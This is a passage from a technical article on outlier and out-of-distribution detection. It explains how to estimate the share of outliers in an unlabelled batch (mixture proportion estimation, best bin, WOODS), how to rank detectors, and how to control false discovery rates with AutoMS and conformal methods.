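Their formula uses π_mix for the ID share, 1 − ρ. With ρ = 10%, an input that is 0.9 times as common in the mixture as in the ID data can't be an outlier. If an input is 1.9 times as common, its outlier density is ten times its ID density.

The correction doesn't change the order of the inputs, so a builder who only wants to rank them doesn't need ρ. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, proved that the best test for telling ID inputs from the mixture is also the best for telling them from the outliers, whatever the outliers are. In the earlier one-dimensional example, training on auxiliary outliers around 4 made the detector accept every test outlier around −4. If a tenth of an unlabelled batch comes from the test outliers, the ratio of mixture to ID density is 0.9 + 0.1 · exp(−4x − 8). This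 ratio rises as x falls, so the detector now flags low values of x, where the test outliers are.

A builder does need ρ to work out how many outliers the detector misses or to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of them.

### Why the data alone can't settle ρ

Suppose 10% of the inputs in one batch are obvious outliers and the rest are ID. In a second batch, 40% are outliers, but three quarters of those look exactly like ID inputs. The two batches have the same distribution, so even infinite data can't distinguish them. In general, moving some of the ID part of a mixture into the outlier part gives an equally valid description of the mixture.

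The usual solution is to assume that the outlier distribution contains no hidden copy of the ID distribution. Formally, P_out is irreducible with respect to P_in if no distribution Q and no γ > 0 satisfy

P_out = (1 − γ) · Q + γ · P_in

Under this condition, ρ has only one possible value. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, a 2013 paper on training with wrong labels, expresses ρ in terms of the largest ID share that fits the data, and shows that this share equals the smallest value of P_mix(A)/P_in(A) over all sets A of possible inputs. Outliers can only add to a region, so we find this share by looking for the kind of ID input that is rarest in the mixture relative to its frequency in ID data.

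Irreducibility can hold even when the outliers overlap with the ID data. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, which satisfy the condition as long as the outliers are no more spread out than the ID inputs.

But some ordinary outliers violate it. Suppose the ID inputs follow N(0,1) and the outliers follow N(0,9), which has the same centre but is three times as wide. The outlier density is never below a third of the ID density, so a third of the outlier distribution could be attributed to the ID distribution. If the true share of outliers is 30%, even a perfect estimator will return 20%.

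Without irreducibility, the data give only a lower bound on ρ, which can make a builder confident that a batch contains outliers. Blanchard and colleagues also proved that no method can give a useful upper bound that holds for all distributions, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. This is true even if the outliers are irreducible, because they may still be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal inputs, so a builder can never be confident that a batch contains no outliers.

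### A classical estimator

The lower bound in the first table comes from comparing two acceptance rates. The detector accepts 88% of the batch and 95% of ID inputs, and 1 − 0.88/0.95 is 7.4%. Blanchard and colleagues turn this into an estimator:

1. Choose a family of detectors, such as one scoring rule with every possible threshold.
2. For each detector, measure the share of the unlabelled batch it accepts, a_mix, and the share of the ID sample it accepts, a_in.
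3. Allow for sampling error by adding a margin ε to a_mix and subtracting one from a_in.
4. Compute 1 − (a_mix + ε)/(a_in − ε) for every detector and keep the largest value.

The result is below ρ with a probability the builder chooses. As both samples grow, it converges to the smallest share that fits the data, provided the family also becomes rich enough.

The guarantee needs a lot of data. For a single scoring rule, with 10,000 inputs in each sample and a 5% error probability per sample, the margin is about 0.1. At the 95% threshold in the example, that would make the lower bound zero, while a million inputs in each sample would raise it to about 5%. No estimator can avoid the problem entirely, because for any fixed sample size there are distributions on which its average error stays above some constant.

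Storey's formula estimates the proportion of true null hypotheses. According to *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018), the 2010 work showed that estimating ρ generalises this problem. Applied to one detector's p-values for a whole batch, the formula again gives the ratio a_mix/a_in, which estimates 1 − ρ.

### Best bin estimation

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, describe the classical estimator as computationally infeasible, since it searches over whole families of classifiers. Their alternative, best bin estimation, trains one network and searches only over its thresholds. ("PU" stands for "positive and unlabelled". Taking ID as positive, their α is 1 − ρ.)

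1. Split the ID sample and the unlabelled batch into training and held-out parts.
2. Train a network to tell ID inputs from unlabelled ones, so that a higher score means "more like the ID sample".
3. For each threshold c, find the share of held-out ID inputs that score at least c, q_in(c), and the same share for the unlabelled inputs, q_mix(c).
4. Choose the c that minimises q_mix(c)/q_in(c) plus a margin for sampling error, which is proportional to 1/q_in(c).
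5. Use the ratio at that threshold, without the margin, as the estimate of 1 − ρ.

One line of the algorithm printed in the paper swaps the two shares, but the text has them right.

The method works because

q_mix(c) / q_in(c) = (1 − ρ) + ρ · q_out(c) / q_in(c)

so the ratio equals 1 − ρ if no outlier scores above c. The top "bin" of scores then contains only ID inputs. A high threshold makes this more likely but leaves fewer inputs to count. Here is an example with a true ρ of 20% and 5,000 held-out inputs in each sample.

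| ID inputs above c | Outliers above c | Expected estimate of ρ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 13.7% | 0.6 points |
| 60% | 5% | 18.3% | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 1% | 19.3% | 2.7 points |
| 1% | 0% | 20.0% | 17 points |

With the margin's error probability set to 10%, the rule would select the second row. Any outliers in the top bin lower the estimate of ρ, so the method tends to underestimate the number of outliers.

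A large network can also memorise the unlabelled ID inputs and give them low scores. Garg and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the ID share and training the network, a procedure they call (TED)ⁿ. After each estimate, they remove that share of the unlabelled training inputs, starting with the ones that look most normal, and train for another pass on what remains.

The table shows each estimator's average absolute error, in percentage points, on mixtures with ρ = 50%. TIcE and KM2, two older estimators, were run on data compressed to 50 dimensions.

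| ID data and outliers | TIcE | KM2 | Best bin | (TED)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against the other five | 25.1 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, two classes (dogs and cats) | 28.6 | 33.1 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 and 5–9 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Film reviews, by sentiment | – | – | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The CIFAR-10 figures for the two newer methods are for a ResNet-18. The best bin column is optimistic because the researchers stopped training when the network was most accurate on labelled data, which a builder wouldn't have. (TED)ⁿ didn't need labelled data to decide when to stop.

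The largest errors are for dogs and cats, which are near outliers for each other. An error of 7.8 points may be tolerable when half the inputs are outliers, but if it stayed the same size at a true share of 5%, the estimate would be useless. Best bin estimation is still in use, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), which notes that its method would also work with any other estimator of the share.

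Narasimhan and colleagues estimate ρ more simply. On an input that can't be an outlier, p_mix/p_in equals 1 − ρ, so they average the estimated ratio over a set of inputs they assume are all of this kind. In their experiments, the set is a random sample of ID images. This is risky because some ID images may lie where outliers also occur. Even if the estimated ratio were perfect, averaging it over all ID inputs would give an estimate of ρ that includes only the outliers in regions where ID inputs never occur. Narasimhan and colleagues also suggest using prototypical training images, which seems safer.

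### A threshold that guarantees detection

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses ρ to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of outliers. Its motivating example is a survey of freshwater insects in which biologists want to see, say, 95% of the specimens from unknown species. The biologists may also have a reasonable idea of how common these specimens are.

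The method scores a clean ID sample and an unlabelled batch with any detector. Let F_in(t) and F_mix(t) be the shares of each that the detector accepts at threshold t. By subtraction, the share of outliers it accepts is

F_out(t) = [ F_mix(t) − (1 − ρ) · F_in(t) ] / ρ

The builder then picks the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms while keeping this estimate at or below 5%. The detection guarantee holds no matter how poor the detector is, but a poor detector will flag many normal inputs to meet it.

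With n inputs in each sample, the method catches at least 95% − ε of outliers with probability 1 − δ if

n > ½ · ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − ρ)/ρ)²

For ε and δ of 5%, n must exceed about 7,900 when ρ is 50%, 315,000 when ρ is 10%, and 35 million when ρ is 1%. The method did better in simulations than this worst case. With 10,000 inputs per sample and a target of 98%, it caught on average 97.5% of outliers when ρ was 10% and 93.2% when ρ was 1%.

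The detection rate was very close to the 95% target on the benchmark datasets with the largest samples. The share of normal inputs flagged ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% across six mostly tabular datasets and was higher on images.

A builder who doesn't know ρ can use an upper bound instead, provided the detector tends to score outliers as more abnormal than ID inputs. But the bound has to be close to the true share. If the true share is 10% and the builder uses 11%, the formula counts ID inputs equal to 1% of the unlabelled data as outliers. To get its estimate of missed outliers down to 5%, the method then has to reject at least 45% of ID inputs, even if the detector separates the two groups perfectly. To avoid this, the upper bound must be no higher than about 10.5%.

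The experiments show the same sensitivity. When Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues overstated ρ by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, detection rose by 1 to 5 points, but the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 points. Understating ρ as 9% when the true share is 10% could make the detector miss about 14% of outliers instead of 5%.

Best bin estimation is therefore not accurate enough to use here, judging by its errors of several points on CIFAR-10, and its estimates tend to be too low. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues hoped that someone would find a method that guarantees a tight upper bound. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem implies that any such method must make assumptions about the outliers.

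The builder could label a random sample of the batch. With 1,000 labels and a true share of 10%, the standard error of the estimated share is about one percentage point, which is still too large for this method. But the sample would contain about 100 outliers, enough to estimate each detector's FPR directly to within a few percentage points.

The guarantee also assumes that future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the batch, although their share may change. The paper excludes adversarial settings, where someone chooses the outliers to evade the detector.

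### Training on the mixture

The ranking result suggests using the unlabelled batch to train the detector, since this doesn't require ρ. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, do this with a method called WOODS. It trains a classifier and a detector together to accept as few of the unlabelled inputs as possible, subject to two constraints:

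- the detector may reject only a small, fixed share of ID training inputs
- the classifier must stay about as accurate as it was before

If a share ρ of the mixture is outliers, a detector accepts (1 − ρ) · TPR + ρ · FPR of the mixture. With the TPR fixed, this can fall only if the FPR falls. WOODS therefore needs no clean set of outliers, whereas outlier exposure treats every auxiliary image as an outlier. WOODS replaces the yes-or-no decisions with smooth losses so that a network can learn from them, and increases the penalty on a constraint whenever training violates it. Its theoretical error bound is proportional to 1/ρ, so it needs much more data when outliers are rare.

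With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and 10% outliers in the mixture, WOODS had an average FPR 48.1 points lower than a strong method that used only ID data, and 7.4 points lower than outlier exposure.

WOODS has an advantage over outlier exposure if its unlabelled data contain the test outliers. *AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes WOODS as sampling its outliers from unlabelled test data, and compares it with the paper's own method, also called AUTO, which updates the network during testing. AUTO treats an image with a very low softmax score as an outlier and immediately trains on it. To keep the network from forgetting its original task, AUTO also trains on one stored ID image per class and penalises changes in the network's predictions. The table gives the average FPR, in per cent, over six outlier sets.

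| ID data | Network | Softmax baseline | Outlier exposure | WOODS | AUTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 46.5 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 52.0 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 83.5 | 58.5 | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 79.2 | 54.0 | 22.7 | 17.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the methods that learn from the test outliers perform far better than the others. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure does better with outliers from other sources, so a clean, broad auxiliary set can be more useful than an unlabelled sample containing the same kind of outliers as the test set.

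Half of the images in AUTO's test stream are outliers, which makes its task easier. If its first filter catches 70% of outliers and wrongly picks out 5% of ID images, then 7% of the images it trains on as outliers are really ID when ρ = 50%, but 88% are when ρ = 1%. Yang and colleagues noticed that AUTO can mistake ID images for outliers early in testing, so they added the penalty on changed predictions.

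### When the test outliers are new

Narasimhan and colleagues tested their mixture-trained method on the kind of outliers found in the mixture and on other kinds. They used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and a measure that combines classification errors with missed outliers. When the test outliers matched those in the mixture, training on the mixture gave the best result on five of seven outlier sets, even though outliers made up only 10% of the mixture. When they didn't match, it gave the best result in only three of ten comparisons, even with 90% outliers in the mixture. In most of the other seven, a version of the method that used only ID data did better.

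WOODS has also been tested on outliers missing from its mixture. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained classifiers to recognise diseases in photographs of apple leaves. The mixture for WOODS combined unlabelled leaves with roughly as many images from ImageNet-O, a varied set of photographs of other subjects. The other methods that trained on outliers used the same ImageNet-O images, but with labels. None of the test sets appeared in training. Figures are FPRs in per cent.

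| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| WOODS | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

WOODS did better than the baseline on all three sets, so some of what it learned carried over to new outliers. But it did much worse than energy fine-tuning, which trains the network to give outliers a higher energy than ID inputs. WOODS also lowered accuracy on the leaves from 93.4% to 91.6%.

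WOODS probably did badly because it lacked labels and its constrained training is hard to get right. Shah reports that this kind of training became unstable on a dataset of this size. The mismatch between training and test outliers can't explain the gap, because every method faced it. The network with an extra class for outliers was almost perfect, so ImageNet-O evidently contains enough information to recognise cars, textures and flowers as outliers.

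The unlabelled batch may also contain no outliers. A network trained to separate two samples from the same distribution can do no better than chance, so the resulting detector is useless. Blanchard and colleagues address this by adding a small number of artificial inputs, spread evenly over the space, to the batch. Without real outliers, the detector learns to flag regions where ID inputs are rare. Any real outliers outnumber the artificial inputs and determine what the detector learns.

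### When the normal data change

Every method so far assumes that the ID inputs in the batch follow the same distribution as the ID sample. In practice, the distribution changes as cameras age, seasons change and some categories become more common. The mixture model does not account for such changes, so it counts them as outliers.

Suppose a new camera makes the detector reject 8% of ID inputs instead of 5%. The estimated share of outliers is then at least 1 − 0.92/0.95, or 3.2%, even in a batch that contains none. Collecting more data does not correct this error, and it makes the builder more confident in the wrong estimate.

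Changes in the mix of classes can cause much larger errors. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and one becomes half as common in deployment, with no outliers. The smallest value of P_mix(A)/P_in(A) is then 0.5, in the region where only that class occurs, so the estimated outlier share is 50%. The mathematics is correct, because the batch could be half normal inputs and half "outliers" that look like the other nine classes. Best bin estimation would be prone to the same error, since its network learns that images of the rarer class are more likely to come from the ID sample. If the class disappeared, the estimate could approach 100%.

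Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, avoid this by letting the class proportions change:

P_mix = Σₖ wₖ · Pₖ + ρ · P_out

Here Pₖ is the distribution of class k, and wₖ is its share of the deployment data, which may differ from its share of the training data. An input counts as an outlier only if no combination of the known classes can explain it.

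Their method, BCOPS, trains a separate classifier for each class to tell its training examples from the unlabelled batch. It gives each input in the batch one p-value per class by comparing the input's score with those of held-out examples from that class. It predicts the set of classes whose p-values are above a threshold, and flags the input as an outlier if the set is empty. With a 5% threshold, the set includes the correct class for at least 95% of the inputs from each known class, so at most 5% of them are wrongly flagged as outliers. This holds even if the class proportions change, because BCOPS calibrates each class separately. BCOPS trains on the same batch in which it looks for outliers, so its results may not carry over to new kinds of outlier.

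The class proportions can come from the same kind of estimator as ρ. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* reduces the problem to mixture proportion estimation, which a builder can apply to one class at a time. In the ten-class example, this would give about 5% for the rarer class and about 95% for the others together, leaving an outlier share near zero. However, each class now needs a region where neither outliers nor other classes occur, and the errors in the ten estimates add up. If each estimate is slightly too high, as best-bin estimates tend to be, the total could hide a small share of real outliers.

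None of this helps when the known classes look different, as with the new camera. Shah describes SCONE, a 2023 extension of WOODS that allows for altered ID images in the mixture and uses an energy margin to keep the detector from rejecting them. A dog in fog and an unknown animal both differ from the original ID data, so separating them requires a further assumption about which changes are harmless. A builder can check that assumption by counting how many of a random sample of flagged inputs belong to a known class.

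## Ranking detectors on an unlabelled batch

A builder who only has to choose among finished detectors doesn't need to know ρ, the outlier share that is so hard to estimate. Suppose every candidate has a TPR of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. Subtracting the expected false alarms, as before, gives the share of outliers it catches:

detection rate = (share flagged − 0.05 · (1 − ρ)) / ρ

All candidates run on the same batch, so ρ and the false-alarm term are the same for each. The detector that flags the most inputs therefore catches the most outliers.

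For example, suppose that out of 10,000 inputs detector A flags 1,300 and detector B flags 900.

| Assumed ρ | False alarms | Outliers A catches | Outliers B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | 458 | 100% | 53% |
| 10% | 450 | 85% | 45% |
| 12% | 440 | 72% | 38% |
| 30% | 350 | 32% | 18% |

A is ahead in every row, whatever ρ is.

This also settles the earlier choice between the energy and Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10, where the better detector depended on whether house numbers made up more than about 56% of the outliers. The builder doesn't need to know the share of house numbers, because the number of inputs each detector flags reflects the mix of outliers in the batch.

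Blanchard and colleagues prove a version that allows for small errors. If a detector accepts a share x more of the mixture than the best candidate does, and its false-alarm rate is ε above the limit, its miss rate is at most (x + (1 − ρ)ε)/ρ above the best candidate's. When outliers make up 10% of the mixture (ρ = 10%), one extra percentage point of false alarms can offset nine points of missed outliers in the share accepted, so the candidates' thresholds need to be accurate.

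### Ranking by AUROC

The same idea works without a threshold. Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues (2026), in *AUCp*, choose among saved versions of a network that detects disease in medical scans. They label every scan in the unlabelled batch "abnormal", label the known healthy scans "normal", and compute the AUROC as if these labels were right. If healthy scans in the batch score like the known healthy ones, the result is

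(1 − ρ) · 50% + ρ · (true AUROC)

With ρ = 10%, true AUROCs of 95% and 85% become 54.5% and 53.5%. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

Siddiquee and colleagues justify the method differently, by showing that the made-up labels approach the true ones as the number of known healthy scans grows. Their own data are far from that limit. The Alzheimer's experiment had 501 known healthy scans and a batch of 385 healthy scans and 268 from patients. By their formula, the AUROC between the made-up labels and the true ones is only 57%. The method still chose better versions of the network than did a standard measure of how realistic its generated images are. The mixture formula explains why this is possible.

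Siddiquee and colleagues point out one serious failure case for the method. A network that scores its training scans as normal and every new scan as abnormal gets a perfect result, even though it can't tell healthy people from patients. They rule this out by assuming that the training scans cover all the variation among healthy people. Comparing the batch with healthy scans held out from training would be safer, because a network that had only memorised its training data would score those scans as abnormal too.

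Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, predict a detector's AUROC from how far apart the two groups of scores in a batch are. They fit the relationship on 150 outlier datasets and test it on 50 others. But they compare one detector's performance across batches, and leave comparing many detectors on one batch to future work.

### How many outliers the batch needs

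If a batch of 10,000 inputs contains only 10 outliers, a detector that catches them all raises 10 more correct alarms than one that misses them all. Each detector also raises about 500 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 22. If the two detectors make their false alarms independently, the better one flags more inputs only about 63% of the time. Detectors that tend to flag the same ID inputs are easier to compare, because their shared false alarms cancel out.

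Errors in the thresholds can matter more. A threshold set on 1,000 validation images typically gives a false-alarm rate that is off by 0.7 percentage points, or about 70 alarms in this batch. For A and B, chance and threshold errors together come to about 90 alarms, so a gap of 400 is convincing. If 1% of the inputs were outliers, a detector that caught 90 of the 100 would lead one that caught 40 by only 50 alarms, well within the error. A larger batch helps only if the clean validation sample grows with it.

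Stricter thresholds also reduce the noise. If each detector rejects only 0.1% of ID inputs, the batch produces about 10 false alarms, give or take three, and a detector that still catches eight of the 10 outliers begins to stand out from this noise. The clean sample must be large enough to set such a threshold.

### AutoMS

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *AutoMS*, let the data decide how strict each threshold should be. Their method controls the false discovery rate among the flagged inputs and picks the detector that flags the most. In this method, a higher score means a more abnormal input. Let m be the number of clean inputs, n the size of the batch and α the target FDR. For each candidate detector:

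1. Remove one clean input, train the detector on the rest, and score the input that was left out. Repeat this for all m clean inputs.
2. Train the detector on all the clean inputs and score the batch.
3. Find the lowest threshold t at which the estimated FDR is at most α:

n · (share of leave-one-out scores at or above t) / (number of batch scores at or above t) ≤ α

4. Flag the batch inputs that score at or above t.

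AutoMS then keeps the detector with the most flagged inputs, which the paper calls discoveries.

The leave-one-out scores are needed because a detector usually scores its own training data as too normal, which would make the estimated number of false alarms too low. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule again sets the threshold, but it is applied across the inputs in a batch for one detector, rather than across detectors for one input as in ZODE.

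Suppose there are 2,000 clean inputs and a batch of 2,000, with α = 10%. For detector A, 12 leave-one-out scores and 120 batch scores exceed the threshold, so its estimated FDR is 12/120, or 10%. For detector B, the counts are 7 and 70, which also give 10%. A catches about 120 − 12 = 108 outliers and B about 70 − 7 = 63, so A is the better choice however many outliers the batch contains.

This comparison uses one target FDR, and the best detector can change with the target. On a dataset of space shuttle readings, a histogram-based detector caught 40.0% of outliers at a target of 5%, while a one-class support vector machine caught 13.9%. At a target of 10%, the histogram-based detector caught 55.4% and the support vector machine caught 91.4%. A builder who wants a TPR of 95% should rank the candidates at that setting, provided the batch has enough outliers.

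### Why choosing the winner can break the guarantee

Controlling the FDR of every candidate doesn't automatically control the FDR of the one selected. False alarms count as discoveries, so a detector that happens to raise many is more likely to be selected. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compare this to taking the largest of ten standard normal variables, which has a mean of about 1.5 even though each variable has a mean of 0.

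The problem is worst when the batch contains no outliers. Every discovery is then false, and a detector with an FDR of 10% makes at least one discovery 10% of the time. At least one of 10 independent detectors would do so 65% of the time, and at least one of 83 almost certainly would. AutoMS would pick that detector. Real detectors trained on the same data are not independent, so the inflation should be smaller. It should also be small when the batch has many outliers, because a few false alarms then make little difference to the ranking.

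AutoMS comes with a theorem that the winner's FDR is at most α in the limit of large samples. The proof bounds the share of false discoveries for all the candidates at once, so the bound also covers whichever one wins. It makes three assumptions:

- The scores don't pile up at any single value.
- Each detector's scores settle down to some fixed function as the clean sample grows, although that function need not be a good detector.
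- The errors shrink fast enough compared with the batch size, the clean sample and the number of detectors.

The proof also restricts AutoMS to thresholds at which the expected number of false alarms meets a minimum that grows with the batch size. This excludes the case where AutoMS makes a few discoveries by chance in a batch without outliers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say the restriction isn't needed in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

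The assumption about rates is very demanding, although the AutoMS paper calls its assumptions mild. A trained detector's scores typically vary with the training sample by an amount proportional to 1/√m, where m is the size of the clean sample. The batch would then have to be much smaller than √m, which is 45 when m is 2,000. The same assumption also requires the batch to be much larger than m^1.5. No batch can meet both requirements, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for AutoMS's control of the FDR.

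### Results with 83 candidates

The candidates in those experiments were 83 combinations of six standard algorithms and their settings. To save time, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues left out 1% of the clean data at a time instead of one input.

The first experiment used synthetic data with 50 dimensions, in which the outliers are centred on the same points as the normal inputs but have twice the variance. It used 2,000 clean inputs and a batch of 2,000, a tenth of them outliers. Individual detectors kept their FDR to the 10% target but differed enormously in how many outliers they caught, and several caught almost none. AutoMS caught more outliers on average than any of them, with an FDR slightly above the target.

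The table gives results on four real datasets, also with 10% outliers and a target FDR of 10%. Each cell shows two percentages, the FDR and the share of outliers caught. The single-split version of AutoMS trains on one part of the clean data and sets thresholds on the rest. "Best single" is the detector that caught the most outliers. Identifying it requires labels. METAOD is an earlier method that chooses a detector using results on past datasets.

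| Dataset | AutoMS | AutoMS, single split | Best single | METAOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 10.6 / 93.3 | 10.5 / 90.5 | 9.0 / 89.0 | 48.7 / 96.0 |
| Card fraud | 9.9 / 75.8 | 9.4 / 75.7 | 8.6 / 67.4 | 50.8 / 85.6 |
| Satellite images | 11.4 / 96.8 | 13.4 / 97.4 | 6.9 / 96.3 | 49.5 / 94.8 |
| Space shuttle | 10.0 / 94.2 | 10.2 / 92.6 | 8.8 / 91.4 | 57.3 / 68.9 |

AutoMS caught more outliers than the best single detector on all four datasets, partly because it accepted more false alarms. For a detector fixed in advance, the expected FDR is 9%, because only 90% of the batch is ID. AutoMS exceeded 9% every time, and the single-split version reached 13.4% on the satellite data. We would expect this inflation from choosing the best-scoring detector, and it is modest when a tenth of the batch is outliers. These experiments don't show how large it would be with very few outliers.

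The comparison with METAOD is less informative. About half of what METAOD flagged was normal, but METAOD doesn't set its threshold to control the FDR. Applying AutoMS's threshold to the detector METAOD chose would have shown which method chooses the better detector.

The candidates were also quick to train. With 100 folds, 83 candidates need more than 8,000 training runs, which would be impractical for large image networks. A builder with trained networks and held-out ID images can use the single-split version without retraining.

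### Keeping the guarantee after the choice

For a single detector, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives an FDR guarantee that holds at any sample size. The method computes each batch input's p-value from held-out clean inputs as before, but adds one to both the count and the total, and then applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the whole batch. This works because an ID input is exchangeable with the held-out ones, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. The basic guarantee is an average over possible held-out samples. A stricter version of the p-values makes it hold, with high probability, for the builder's particular sample.

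Picking the detector with the most discoveries breaks exchangeability, because it favours detectors that happen to score the batch as more abnormal than the held-out inputs. Choosing the detector on some of the data and testing on the rest avoids this, but leaves less data for each step. Several newer methods use all the data for both steps by making a choice that can't depend on whether a normal input came from the batch or the held-out set.

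*AdaDetect*, the method in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022), applies this idea to training a classifier that separates one part of the clean data from a pool of the remaining clean data and the batch. The training labels don't distinguish the pool's clean data from the batch, so that clean data can still be used for calibration. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (2024) extends the idea to choosing a score for a related problem, finding inputs whose unknown label meets some requirement. It notes that AutoMS offers only a large-sample guarantee that depends on stable training.

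*Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (Huo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with AutoMS, develops a version with a finite-sample guarantee. It treats the choice of detector as part of the score. An exact version would repeat the choice for every reordering of the data, which is far too slow. The practical version pools one batch input at a time with the clean inputs and counts how many discoveries each detector makes, without using the information about which member of the pool came from the batch. The input gets its p-value from the detector with the most discoveries, so different inputs can have different detectors. A final correction accounts for the dependence between the p-values.

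*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) also chooses a detector for each input, but replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the input is ID, so a large one is evidence of an outlier. To flag k inputs in a batch of n, each needs an e-value of at least n/(αk). With a batch of 100 and α = 10%, flagging 20 inputs requires e-values of at least 50. This rule keeps the FDR at or below α however the e-values depend on one another. Ordinary p-values don't have this guarantee. The paper gives an example, with three clean inputs and a batch of two, in which using p-values after selecting the detector raises the FDR above α, but in its larger simulations the FDR with p-values stayed within α.

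They tested the method on language model prompts, using 2,000 harmless prompts as the clean sample and batches of 80 harmless and 20 malicious prompts. The 12 candidates combined three ways of turning text into numbers with four versions of a tree-based detector. For each prompt, the method averaged the scores of the three candidates it ranked highest, giving more weight to those with a higher rank. It caught nearly as many malicious prompts as the best single candidate, which they could identify only with labels.

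Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pair every batch input with a held-out clean one. To compare detectors, they hide which member of each pair came from the batch. If either member looks very abnormal, they treat it as the batch input, and otherwise they pick one at random. They count each detector's discoveries under these assigned labels, then run the detector with the most discoveries on the pairs with their true labels. The method needs an extra clean input for every input in the batch. It doesn't use labelled outliers to choose the detector, because outliers that differ from those in the batch could lead to the wrong choice.

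### Outliers that have not arrived yet

These guarantees concern only false alarms in the current batch, so the chosen detector may still miss the next kind of outlier. Suppose 1,000 images in a batch of 10,000 show house numbers. With the FPRs that Sun, Ming and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector would flag about 1,360 images and the energy detector about 910, so the builder would choose Mahalanobis. If the next outliers were scenes from LSUN, the Mahalanobis detector would accept 68% of them and the energy detector 10%.

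Repeating the ranking on each new batch would eventually correct the choice, but only after enough of the new outliers had arrived to affect the counts. This delay matters most when missing a single outlier would be very harmful. In that case, a pool of detectors may work better because it doesn't depend on past outliers.

### When the most alarms are false

The ranking also assumes that ID inputs in the batch resemble the clean sample. Suppose a new camera makes detector A flag 12% of ID images, while B still flags 5%. In a batch of 10,000 images with 100 outliers, if A misses every outlier and B catches them all, A flags 1,188 images and B flags 595. A then ranks first because of its false alarms, even though it detects no outliers. AutoMS and the conformal methods have the same weakness, since they too estimate false alarms from the clean sample.

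*Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) measures how a mismatch between calibration and test data affects the false discovery rate (FDR) in a related task, screening molecules for a desired property. When the calibration molecules shared core structures with the training data but the test molecules did not, the FDR was 29.8%, 30.3% and 35.8% at targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. When the calibration molecules also had new core structures, it was 13.9%, 16.5% and 30.2%. These estimates are noisy, and the difference was statistically significant only at the 20% target.

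If the builder knows how the normal inputs have changed, Lee, Popov and Ren's method can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to clean inputs that have become more common. This could work when, for instance, the clean prompts came from a known subset of users. It requires the ratio of new to old ID density, which the builder usually doesn't have. Estimating that ratio from the batch would count the outliers as a change in the normal data.

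The builder can check the ranking without this assumption by labelling a small number of inputs. Inputs that both detectors flag, or that neither flags, don't affect which detector catches more outliers, so the builder only needs to label samples of the inputs on which they disagree. In the camera example, every image that only A flags is normal. If the two detectors' false alarms are independent, about 19% of the images that only B flags are outliers, so labelling 50 images from each group would almost certainly show that B is the better detector.
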